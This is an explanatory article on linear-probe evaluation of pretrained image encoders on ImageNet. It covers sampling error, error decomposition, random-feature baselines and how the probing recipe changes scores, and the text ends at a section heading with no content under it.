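# Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, and how it depends on the test set and on random seeds

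## Linear probes, the ImageNet test sets and sampling error

Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet is a standard measure of the quality of a pretrained image network. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a researcher trains a very simple classifier to name the object in the image from those numbers alone, leaving the network unchanged. The score is the percentage of unseen images that the classifier labels correctly. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its usual version covers 1,000 categories. Papers commonly report the score to a tenth or a hundredth of a percentage point, so it matters how much of it comes from the network and how much from the test images, their labels and chance.

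### Encoders, frozen features and fine-tuning

A neural network for images is a mathematical function that takes a picture's grid of pixel values as input and has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a computer runs many examples through the network, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights a little to lower the loss. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, usually on a large and general collection of images. An encoder is the pretrained network that turns an image into a vector, which is a fixed-length, ordered list of numbers. These numbers are the image's features. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that was a common test bed for years, produces 2,048 of them for each image.

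Some pretraining uses human labels, but self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the images themselves, through an invented exercise called a pretext task. In one early task, the network predicted the colours of a photograph from a black-and-white version. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) describes a later one, which hides about 70 percent of an image's patches and has the network reconstruct them. Self-supervised learning is attractive because unlabelled images are cheap. But success at a pretext task does not by itself show that the features are useful for other tasks, and nobody can test an encoder on every possible task. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the usual scores as proxies for performance on unmeasured tasks.

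There are two main ways to score an encoder on a labelled classification task. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on the task, together with a new classifier on top. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained with labels on the encoder's frozen features, which are the vectors it outputs when its weights are no longer updated. *CODI* (2026), a recent paper on self-supervised encoders, reports a linear evaluation that optimises only the classification heads and a full fine-tuning that updates the entire network along with a randomly initialised head. Many papers also report a k-nearest neighbours score, which involves no further training and labels an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features.

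### The probe as a formula

Write x for an image and f for the encoder. The probe computes

z = f(x)

s = Wz + b

where z is the feature vector with D entries, W is a table of 1,000 rows and D columns, and b is a list of 1,000 constants. Each entry of s is the score of one class, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With ResNet-50, as in the configuration that VISSL's *Benchmark* page gives for this software library, the probe maps 2,048 features to 1,000 classes. That makes 2,049,000 adjustable numbers, and the labels can influence nothing else.

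To train the probe, one first converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_1000)).

The loss for an image whose label is y is the cross-entropy, −log p_y. It is about 0.1 if the probe gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01. Training adjusts only W and b to minimise the average loss over the training images; the weights inside f stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that this makes the problem convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. A real training run still stops short of the minimum, and where it stops depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

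The probe predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of held-out images for which the predicted class matches the given label. Blind guessing among 1,000 equally common classes would score 0.1%. The probe is called "linear" because its boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space, so it does well only if the encoder's features already allow flat boundaries to separate the classes.

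### Where the practice came from

Two lines of work arrived at the method in 2016. In March, *Colorful Image Colorization* presented a network trained to add colour to grey photographs. To test whether the network had also learned anything about objects, the paper froze it and trained linear classifiers on each of its convolutional layers with ImageNet's labels. It tested fine-tuning separately, on a smaller dataset called PASCAL. In October, Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probes" for such classifiers, which they used for diagnosis, and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without altering what they measure. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels, probe error fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers, dropping at almost every step in between.

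Ranking self-supervised methods by this test came out of the colorization work. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) adopted the test and compared about a dozen methods in one table, all built on variants of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network. The paper's own method reached 35.4% at its best layer, compared with 50.5% for the same architecture pretrained with labels and 17.1% with random weights. The setup had become standard by 2019, when *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* applied it "strictly" to ResNet-50. Newer encoders score much higher. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), a probe on DINOv3-B/16, one of the smaller encoders in a self-supervised family from Meta, scores 83.56%.

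The practice spread in large part because it takes little computation. Most of the computation goes into passing images through the encoder, and all probes on the same encoder can share that pass. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) uses this to try 25 settings at once for each type of probe. *CanViT* (2026) computes the features beforehand and stores them on disk, so training a probe no longer involves the encoder. Neither method works for fine-tuning, because every setting produces a different encoder.

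The other advantage of a linear probe is that it leaves the encoder unchanged. The probe uses the features exactly as pretraining produced them, whereas a good score after fine-tuning is partly due to training on the labels, which changes the features. Researchers can also attach further probes to the same network for other tasks, as *CODI* does for outlining objects and estimating depth.

### ImageNet-1k and its validation set

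The full ImageNet collection holds more than 14 million images. The benchmark is a subset that its creators fixed for an annual competition, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they built it. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each image contained an object of the intended category. The categories include everyday objects as well as finer distinctions, such as 120 breeds of dog. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows other objects.

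The list of classes has not changed since 2012, and the dataset with these classes is known as ImageNet-1k. It has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and an official test set of 100,000 images.

Almost nobody uses that official test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains that the organisers never released its labels and limited how many predictions competitors could submit to a server. The validation set has public labels and can be used any number of times, so most publications report accuracy on it, and researchers now use "validation" and "test" interchangeably for these 50,000 images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) still calls top-1 accuracy on the validation set the most universally reported metric in visual recognition.

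Researchers often choose settings on the same images they use for the final score. *Growing to See* (2026) trains seven linear heads on the same frozen features, one per learning rate, and reports the best final validation accuracy. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) does the same with five base learning rates.

The same probe can also be scored on three later benchmarks. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"), which relabels the original validation images and allows several correct labels per image. ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues released in August 2026, re-annotates the whole validation set with several labels and boxes per image. ImageNet-V2, which Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, contains 10,000 new images of the same classes.

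### Sampling error of one accuracy

Even with perfect labels, an accuracy on 50,000 images is an estimate. Another 50,000 photographs of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, and sampling error is the name for this uncertainty. Suppose that the n test images are random draws from a large pool, and that the classifier would be right on a share p of the pool. Each image is then like the toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability p, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is

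√( p(1 − p) / n ).

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For an accuracy of 75% on the validation set, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50,000), or 0.19 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about plus or minus 0.38 points. For an accuracy of 61% on the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, the interval is about plus or minus 0.96 points. Most of the difference comes from ImageNet-V2 having a fifth as many images, which widens the interval by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

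Recht and colleagues report such intervals with their results, calculated by a slightly more exact method. VGG-19, an older network, scores 74.2% (interval 73.8 to 74.6) on the validation set and 61.9% (interval 60.9 to 62.8) on ImageNet-V2. This 12-point gap is far larger than sampling error could produce.

The formula slightly overestimates the sampling error for ImageNet. Both test sets contain a fixed number of images per class, which removes the chance variation in the mix of easy and hard classes that the coin-toss model includes. The formula is also too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the classifier. For a modest number of choices, this matters less than one might fear. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that 257,397 models with a true accuracy of 75.6% could be evaluated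 on the 50,000-image test set with a 95% probability that every measured accuracy would be within one percentage point of the true value. That guarantee assumes the models were fixed in advance, and it allows errors of up to a point, which is large when the differences in dispute are tenths of a point.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Most papers compare two models to find which is better. The two separate intervals are the wrong way to judge this, because both models are tested on the same images. Both models tend to get a blurred or mislabeled image wrong and an easy one right, so much of the random error from the choice of images cancels in the difference between their accuracies.

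A paired comparison takes advantage of this. Sort the test images into those that both models get right, those that both get wrong, those that only model A gets right (a share a of the total) and those that only model B gets right (a share b). The difference in accuracy is a − b, and the images on which both succeed or both fail contribute nothing to it. Let d = a + b be the share of images that exactly one model gets right. The standard error of the difference is

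√( (d − (a − b)²) / n ), which is about √(d / n)

whenever the two accuracies are close.

Suppose exactly one of the two models is correct on d = 10% of the images, which is 5,000 images in the validation set. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the correct one on any of these images, and their numbers of correct answers would differ by at most about 139 in 95% of cases. Divided by 50,000, that is 0.28 percentage points. On ImageNet-V2, the corresponding figure is 0.62 points. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval on the difference, in percentage points, for other values of d.

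| Share of images that exactly one model gets right (d) | Validation set (50,000 images) | ImageNet-V2 (10,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 37.5% | 0.54 | 1.20 |

The last row is for two models with 75% accuracy whose mistakes are independent. The mistakes of real models overlap much more. Mania and colleagues compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The average d was therefore about 15%.

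An average over all pairs includes pairs of strong and weak models, which raises the average d because d is always at least as large as the gap in accuracy. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) splits d into the accuracy gap plus twice the share of images that only the weaker model gets right. Across the same 66 models, that share was always below 9%, and it was below 5% for 76% of the pairs. For two models of nearly equal accuracy, d therefore stayed below about 18%. But the share was larger for pairs close in accuracy, so 10% may be a little low for models with similar accuracy and different designs. The 66 models were also complete classifiers from 2018 and earlier, not linear probes on today's encoders. Two probes on closely related encoders could well disagree less.

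Calculating d, the share of images that only one of the two probes classifies correctly, requires each model's predictions image by image. Published accuracies can still show how small d must be for a gap to exceed sampling error. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* lists 83.56% for DINOv3-B/16 and 83.44% for DINOv2-Reg-B/14, an encoder from the previous generation of the same family. The gap of 0.12 points amounts to 60 of the 50,000 images. If d is 10%, the gap is well within the 0.28-point margin for sampling error. The margin shrinks as d falls, but the gap would exceed it only if the probes differed in correctness on fewer than about 940 images, less than 2% of the set. This calculation covers only the choice of test images, and a new training run with a different random seed would also change the accuracies.

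## What a high linear-probe score says about the features

### Information and linear access

Features can determine an image's class completely and still give a linear probe a poor score. A case with four points shows how. Label the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) "same", and the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) "different". Textbooks call this pattern XOR. The two coordinates settle the label, but no linear classifier gets all four points right. Suppose a classifier predicts "same" whenever the score

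s = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + b

is positive. The scores of the two "same" points add up to 2b, because their coordinates cancel, and so do the scores of the two "different" points. A perfect classifier would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative or zero, which is impossible if they are equal. Three out of four is the best possible result. The rule "x_1 + x_2 is greater than 1" achieves it, with an error only at (−1, −1).

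Adding the product x_1·x_2 as a third feature makes a perfect classifier possible using that feature alone, because it equals 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". The product puts the label into a form that a weighted sum can use, but it adds no information, since it depends only on the two coordinates.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this distinction a mathematical definition. Let V be the set of classifiers that one allows, for example all linear ones. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average cross-entropy that a member of V can reach on the labels Y without any features, and H_V(Y|X) for the lowest it can reach with the features X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

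I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The XOR coordinates have one bit of mutual information with the label, but their V-information for linear classifiers is zero, because the cross-entropy is lowest when both weights are zero and the classifier gives each label a probability of one half everywhere. A probe trained to the minimum of this loss would therefore not find even the rule that classifies three of the four points correctly. Adding the product of the coordinates as a third feature raises the V-information to one bit.

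A high linear-probe score shows that the encoder has made information about the classes linearly accessible. The encoder computes its features from the pixels, so the features cannot have more mutual information with the classes than the pixels do, but they can have more usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text but is far less useful to a reader. Similarly, a linear classifier on raw ImageNet pixels reaches a top-1 accuracy of only 3.4%, according to *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (Amid, Anil and colleagues, 2022). A low score does not show that the information is missing, since, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a highly nonlinear encoding can hold plenty of information, with little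 of it usable.

This is also why researchers chose such a weak classifier. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) gives the usual reason, which is that linear classifiers have little discriminative power of their own, so their accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the features.

That rationale weakens as the number of features grows. The three features of the extended XOR example place the four points at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can divide those corners in any way, so a linear classifier could fit all 16 possible labellings. With enough features, success on the training points proves little, and only testing on new points can show whether the classifier has learned a pattern.

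### Four sources of error

A single accuracy does not separate these possibilities. The probe may fail because the features do not allow flat boundaries between the classes, or because it had too few labelled images to find the right ones. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split the error of a linear probe into four terms:

error = approximation + usability + probe generalization + encoder generalization.

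The approximation error is the error that remains with the best possible weights for the encoder's architecture and the linear classifier on top. The representation usability error is the error that the actual pretraining method adds, even with unlimited pretraining images and unlimited labels for the probe. It is large if the method does not produce linearly separable classes. The probe generalization error comes from training the probe on a finite number of labelled images, and the encoder generalization error comes from pretraining on a finite number of images.

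Because the supply of images is limited and pretraining more encoders is expensive, Dubois and colleagues use one existing encoder, pretrained on ImageNet's training set, and change only the images that train and test the probe. The table shows the four error rates they estimate. The last column is for a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method from 2021, and is calculated by adding up the published terms.

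| Encoder | Images that train the probe | Images that test it | Error with DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained with labels | Training set | Same training set | 0.85% |
| Encoder under study | Training set | Same training set | 1.08% |
| Encoder under study | Training set without 50,000 images | Those 50,000 images | 22.50% |
| Encoder under study | Training set | Validation set | 25.83% |

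The first error rate in the column is the approximation error, and the increase at each later row gives the next term: 0.23 points for usability, 21.42 for probe generalization and, up to rounding, 3.34 for encoder generalization. The probe correctly classifies almost 99% of its own training images. It misclassifies more than a fifth of the images used to pretrain the encoder but not to train the probe, and the error rate is only about three points higher on images new to both.

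In older methods, usability error was the largest part of the total. Jigsaw, from 2016, pretrains a network on puzzles made from image tiles. A ResNet-50 pretrained this way had a total error of 64.19%, of which 45.86 points were usability error and 13.76 were probe generalization error. Dubois and colleagues made the same calculation for 169 pretrained encoders with 28 training objectives and 20 architectures. In the best ImageNet-pretrained model of each year, usability error was the largest term at first and fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. Since SimCLR, an influential 2020 method that trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same image, probe generalization error has been the largest. Approximation error was negligible throughout, and encoder generalization error stayed small. The study predates DINOv3 and other recent encoders.

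The split between usability error and probe generalization error is known less precisely than it is reported. A probe on 2,048 features has about two million parameters, compared with 1.28 million training images, so it can fit some of its training labels for the same reason that the extended XOR features fit arbitrary ones. Its training error is then lower than the error of the best linear classifier on all images of this kind. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which makes the usability error look too small and the probe generalization error too large. We therefore can't conclude from the usability error that a linear classifier with unlimited labels would reach 99% accuracy on DINO's features.

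Still, a formula based on the estimated error terms and the number of labelled images, with two fitted parameters, explained 94% of the variance in accuracy for amounts of training data not used in the fit. The order of counting the two generalization terms is arbitrary, but reversing it changed the results little. A more serious limitation is that the probe's training images must belong to the pretraining data. Encoders such as CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, do not meet this condition, so their estimated terms are harder to interpret.

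### What feature dimension trades away

Two hypothetical encoders show the extremes of the trade-off between usability and probe generalization. The first gives every image the same features. Its probe is useless, but its generalization error is zero because it performs equally badly on training images and new ones. The second gives each image its own feature, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all others. Its probe fits the training set perfectly but does no better than chance on new images.

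Changing the number of features moves real encoders along this scale. Dubois and colleagues compared models that differ only in feature dimension and fitted a straight line to each error against the logarithm of the dimension. For each unit increase in the logarithm, usability error fell by 3.9 points and probe generalization error rose by 3.8. These changes nearly cancel when the probe is trained on all of ImageNet's labels, but with few labels the rise in probe generalization error outweighs the fall in usability error.

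We can see this without retraining, because a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) provides feature vectors of several lengths. For MUGS, a self-supervised method, the longer vector in the table below has four times as many features as the shorter one. The accuracies are percentages.

| Encoder | Features per image | All labels | 1% of labels | 3 labels per class |
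|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUGS ViT-S/16 | 1,536 | 77.3 | 62.9 | 49.6 |
| MUGS ViT-S/16 | 384 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 57.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 1,280 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 63.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 1,024 | 84.3 | 76.5 | 65.5 |

For MUGS, the shorter vector scores 0.3 points lower on the standard benchmark but 8.3 points higher with three labels per class. The ranking of different encoders can also change with the number of labels. SwAV on a wide ResNet-50 beats MSN on a large vision transformer by 76% to 74% with all labels, but loses by 37% to 63% with three per class.

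The nominal number of features matters less than the number of directions in which the features actually vary. If pretraining has gathered the images into C tight clusters, a linear classifier can separate the clusters in every possible way only if the features span at least C − 1 dimensions, as the four XOR points needed three. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, measured the number of directions with an "effective rank",

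exp(−Σ p_k log p_k),

where the p_k are the singular values of the table of network outputs, scaled to add up to 1. Singular values measure how far the outputs spread in each direction, and the effective rank is highest if the spread is even. They computed it for 110 models from five families of methods, on the outputs of a small extra network that sits on top of the encoder during pretraining. Within a family, a high rank was necessary for good probe accuracy on the encoder's features but not sufficient, and they advise against comparing ranks between families.

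Other design choices reduced one kind of error without increasing the other. Vision transformers had lower probe generalization error than ResNets and no worse usability error. Larger encoders had lower usability error and no worse probe generalization error. Training objectives that reconstruct hidden parts of an image did badly on usability. For example, a BEiT encoder had a total error of 57.19%, including 41.06 points of usability error. Dubois and colleagues use this to explain why MAE, a similar method, does poorly in linear probing but well after fine-tuning. Reconstruction requires the features to preserve the image's content, but not in a linearly accessible form. These comparisons mostly use published models; the researchers pretrained only 14 of the 169 themselves and warn against interpreting the comparisons as causal.

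### Random networks as a baseline

Even a network that has learned nothing can pass a linear probe if it has enough features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) set out the argument. Let z(x) be some property of an image x, such as the position of an object, and let each random feature ψ be a fixed function drawn by chance. For a broad class of properties, one can write z(x) as an average of β·ψ(x) over all the random features that could have come up, where each feature has its own weight β. Now draw only d of them and take the average of their β·ψ(x). This is a weighted sum of d features, so a linear probe can compute it. It is also an average of d independent random terms whose expected value is z(x), so its mean squared error is at most

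K²R² / d,

where K limits the size of the features and R measures how complicated the property is for features of this kind. Doubling the number of features halves the bound, and nothing in the argument requires the network to have seen an image before.

The number of features this takes in practice depends on R, and for ImageNet's classes it is evidently very large. Amid and colleagues built random features from ResNet-18 networks with random weights, one feature per network. A linear classifier reached 10.3% with 4,096 of these features and 12.2% with 31,568, so nearly eight times as many features added less than two points. The random AlexNet that Zhang, Isola and Efros tested reached 17.1% at its best layer. These scores are higher than those from guessing (0.1%) and raw pixels (3.4%), but a modern score of more than 80% is clearly the result of pretraining.

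For simpler properties, the baseline can be so high that a high probe score is no evidence of learning. Kutluozen and colleagues generated drawings of scenes with four people and two animals and trained a linear probe to recover the positions of all six. They measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for. The probe scored 0.93 on features from a pretrained ResNet-50, 0.95 on features from the same architecture with random weights, and 0.995 on the pixels of a shrunken image.

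### Two kinds of features that pass the same probe

High probe accuracy is often used as evidence that a network represents some property of the world along a direction of its own. Kutluozen and colleagues examine the strongest version of this claim. They call an encoder a linear world model of certain factors, such as the positions in the drawings, if its features are a linear function of those factors plus a small remainder. Features like the random ones above are at the opposite extreme, because the factors are one of many linear readouts and most of the variation is unrelated to them.

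A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the features consist of k independent factors, each with variance 1, followed by M other numbers with variance s² that are uncorrelated with the factors. A linear probe recovers the factors perfectly, since it only has to copy them. If one instead predicts the features from the factors, the share of the features' variance that the prediction explains is

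k / (k + s²M).

If an encoder's features consist of two factors and 98 unrelated numbers of the same variance, predicting the features linearly from the factors explains 2% of the features' variance. Kutluozen and colleagues propose this reversed prediction as a diagnostic and call it reverse predictivity. Linear predictions from r independent factors can vary in at most r directions, so they cannot explain more than the share of variance in the features' first r principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. Dividing by this ceiling makes encoders easier to compare.

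The other two diagnostics are spectral concentration and a transfer test. Spectral concentration addresses where the factors lie. It scales the r strongest principal components to equal variance and measures how much of that variance the factors predict linearly. The transfer test checks whether a probe trained under one condition still works under another. In the drawings, the two conditions are an underwater style and a Western style with the same layout.

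A simulation with two known factors confirmed that ordinary probing cannot distinguish the cases. The probe reached an R² of 1.000 on a random network and on two trained ones, all with 1,024 features. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained to report the factors, and 0.99 for one trained the same way but with a penalty on large weights. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance requires large weights, which the penalty discourages. This probably explains why the factors came to dominate the features.

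Pretrained encoders fall between the extremes. The table compares DINOv3-B/16 with the same architecture with random weights, on the 12 position coordinates in the drawings and on 40 yes-or-no face attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Measure | Drawings, pretrained | Drawings, random | CelebA, pretrained | CelebA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe (R²) | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
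| Reverse predictivity | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Reverse predictivity as share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 | no second style | no second style |

On the drawings, the relative gap between pretrained and random weights is much wider in reverse predictivity than in ordinary probing. All six vision transformers showed this advantage, whether they were trained with labels, captions or self-supervision. Yet the factors account for less than a fifth of DINOv3's variance. In larger DINOv3 encoders, the factors are easier to decode but account for a smaller share of the variance. From the small to the large version, the ordinary R² rises from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse predictivity falls from 0.26 to 0.17. That seems reasonable for a general-purpose encoder, which has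 to represent many other things.

The diagnostics also have weaknesses. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, reverse predictivity was 0.61 for a random DINOv3 and 0.09 for the pretrained one. Position and size account for much of the variation in such images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. In two of six comparisons on similar benchmarks, the winner depended on how the factors were coded as numbers. The transfer test also did not clearly separate CLIP from its random counterpart on the drawings (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat low values as evidence against a linear world model but do not treat high values as proof of one.

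They conclude that high probe accuracy is not sufficient evidence of a linear representation, because wide random features also achieve it. Nor is it necessary, because a network can store more factors than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Suppose three factors, z_1, z_2 and z_3, lie along directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the features are their sum. The features are then linear in the factors, but reading along the first direction gives z_1 − z_2/2 − z_3/2 instead of z_1. No linear probe can recover three independent values from two numbers. A nonlinear method might, if only one or two factors are active at a time.

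### Usefulness to a simple classifier

One can defend the ImageNet benchmark by arguing that it is meant to measure how useful the features are to a simple classifier, not to describe their geometry. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses probes in this way. It fits a linear probe, with a penalty on large weights, to networks' features at each stage of training. The probe stands in for the best linear classifier that the features allow. If it does much better than the network's own final layer, the problem is in the final layer rather than the features.

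The defence succeeds against the objection from random features. If a linear classifier could use a random network's features to name the objects in new photographs, those features would be useful, whatever their shape. V-information makes this notion of usefulness precise, since the cross-entropy of a well-trained linear probe on new images estimates H_V(Y|X), where V is the set of linear classifiers. Top-1 accuracy measures the same thing more crudely.

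But how useful features are to a simple classifier depends on conditions that the score doesn't capture. One is how many labeled images are available, as the reversal between SwAV and MSN shows. Another is the size of the classifier. A probe on the long MUGS vector has 1,537,000 parameters and a probe on the short one has 385,000, so encoders of different widths do not get equally simple classifiers. The score also applies only to images like those used to train the probe. When Kutluozen and colleagues averaged DINOv3's features over all patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within one drawing style and 0.65 across styles. Finally, the score applies only to frozen features, and encoders like MAE are much more useful after fine-tuning than their probe scores suggest. Usefulness for tasks other than ImageNet's has to be tested separately.

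A high score supports the claim that a linear classifier trained on these features with about 1.28 million labels can recognise ImageNet's classes in similar photographs. Random networks do very badly on the same task, so we can attribute the high score to pretraining. A lead of a few tenths of a point, even if it exceeds sampling error, does not show that one encoder is more useful in general, because changing the length of the feature vector can produce a lead of that size.

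A linear-probe score is only a lower bound on how much information about the classes the features contain. Features that support 80% accuracy must contain at least the information needed to reach it, but features with a low score may contain just as much in a form that the probe cannot use.

Claims about the form of the features need the most additional evidence. A high ImageNet score shows that some weighted sums of the features distinguish the classes well, but not that the classes account for much of the variation in the features, or that the same weighted sums would work on different kinds of images. Kutluozen and colleagues tested positions, simple shapes and facial attributes, not ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their figure of about a third of the ceiling does not directly apply to those classes. Anyone making such a claim about the classes would have to predict the features from them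 and compare the result with that for a random network of the same architecture.

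## How the probing recipe changes the score of one frozen encoder

Two research groups can train a linear probe on the same encoder with the same images and publish different scores. For DINOv3-B/16, *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* reports 83.56%, while *Attention, Please!* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.0%. This 0.44-point difference is nearly four times DINOv3-B/16's lead over DINOv2-Reg-B/14 in the first paper. DINO's base-size vision transformer scores 77.3% in *Attention, Please!*, but *Stare at What You See* (2022), which collects earlier results, gives the original paper's score as 78.2%.

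The term "linear probe" means only that the classifier is linear. It doesn't specify which encoder outputs the classifier uses, whether they are rescaled first, how large the input images are, or how the classifier is trained.

### What the classifier reads

A vision transformer outputs one vector, called a patch token, for each patch of the image. Many also output a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches. A probe can use the class token, the average of the patch tokens, or both, from the last layer or an earlier one.

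The measured gap between two encoders can depend on this choice. Wu, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Representation by Design in Generation*, trained two versions of a diffusion transformer, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The versions differ only in that the second has an additional training objective for the class token. The table shows linear-probe accuracy (%) for different outputs of the two networks.

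| Features | Baseline | With extra objective | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patch token, block 18 | 59.85 | 61.01 | 1.16 |
| Average patch token, block 20 | 60.05 | 70.08 | 10.03 |
| Average patch tokens of blocks 14, 16, 18 and 20, joined | 62.60 | 70.52 | 7.91 |
| Class token, block 18 | 63.49 | 72.90 | 9.41 |

The new objective barely changes the score when the probe reads the patches at block 18, but raises it by ten points at block 20. Wu and colleagues chose block 20 after looking at the results for each block, and they publish the whole curve.

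Researchers often rescale the features before the classifier. Wu and colleagues standardise each feature: they subtract its mean over the training set and divide by its standard deviation. A linear classifier can undo any such rescaling through its weights, so the set of possible classifiers stays the same. What changes is the course of training. Suppose one multiplies all features by c. The weights W/c now give the same scores that W gave before, but the gradient that drives each step is c times as large. Each step therefore moves the weights c times as far, towards a target that is c times as close. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η on the rescaled features acts like a learning rate of

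c²η

on the original ones. Features ten times as large need a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

This is probably one reason published learning rates differ so widely. *VICReg* (2021) trains its probe on a ResNet-50 with a learning rate of 0.02. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) uses 30 for SimSiam, another self-supervised method, following the advice of SimSiam's creators. Either value could be badly wrong for the other encoder, and a probe trained with the wrong learning rate understates what the features can do.

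Input resolution changes the encoder's features. *CanViT* trains probes for the smaller DINOv3 encoders at 512 by 512 pixels, which gives 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead of the 196 at the usual 224 by 224. More patches preserve more detail but require more computation. *Efficient Probing heads*, a page of downloadable classifiers from the group behind *Attention, Please!*, lists 87.11% for the encoder MetaCLIP2 ViT-bigG/14 and 88.12% for its 378-pixel version.

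### How the classifier trains

In *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer warned that a probe's accuracy is sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, and that training may take many epochs (passes through the training set) to converge. Published recipes still vary widely. *SINDER* (2024) trains the probe for 10 epochs, *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) for 40 and *VICReg* for 100.

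Training the probe for longer helps some encoders more than others. Psomas and colleagues report that a base-size masked autoencoder, tested with the attention-based probe described below, reached 60.0% after 10 epochs and 75.6% after 90. DINOv3-B/16 scored 84.4% at both points. The gap between the two encoders was about 24 points after 10 epochs and 9 after 90.

Augmentation means showing the classifier a slightly different version of each training image in every epoch, usually a random crop that may also be mirrored. It should reduce the probe's generalization error, which Dubois and colleagues found to be the largest part of the total error for modern encoders. But every new version requires another pass through the encoder. Kolesnikov and colleagues avoided these extra passes in most of their experiments by computing the features once and fitting the classifier with L-BFGS, an efficient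 method for convex problems. They switched to ordinary gradient descent with augmentation when they compared their results with the literature. *CanViT* stores the features of augmented images, and each further extraction run adds a new set of versions.

Regularisation is usually weight decay, which pulls the classifier's weights towards zero. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023) turns it off, on the grounds that it generally lowers linear-probe accuracy, and *VICReg* sets it to one millionth. Such weak regularisation makes sense with 1.28 million labels, because there is less overfitting to prevent than with only a few labels per class.

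Even with a fixed probing recipe, the ranking of pretraining methods depends on the network's architecture. Kolesnikov and colleagues tested four pretext tasks on several architectures. On a standard ResNet-50, predicting the relative position of two image patches scored highest (46.8%) and predicting an image's rotation scored lowest (41.7%). On RevNet-50, a variant with invertible layers, rotation scored highest (47.3%) and relative patch position fell to 40.6%. Making RevNet-50 four times as wide, with 8,192 features instead of 2,048, raised the rotation score to 53.7%.

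### Masked autoencoders, where the probe and fine-tuning disagree

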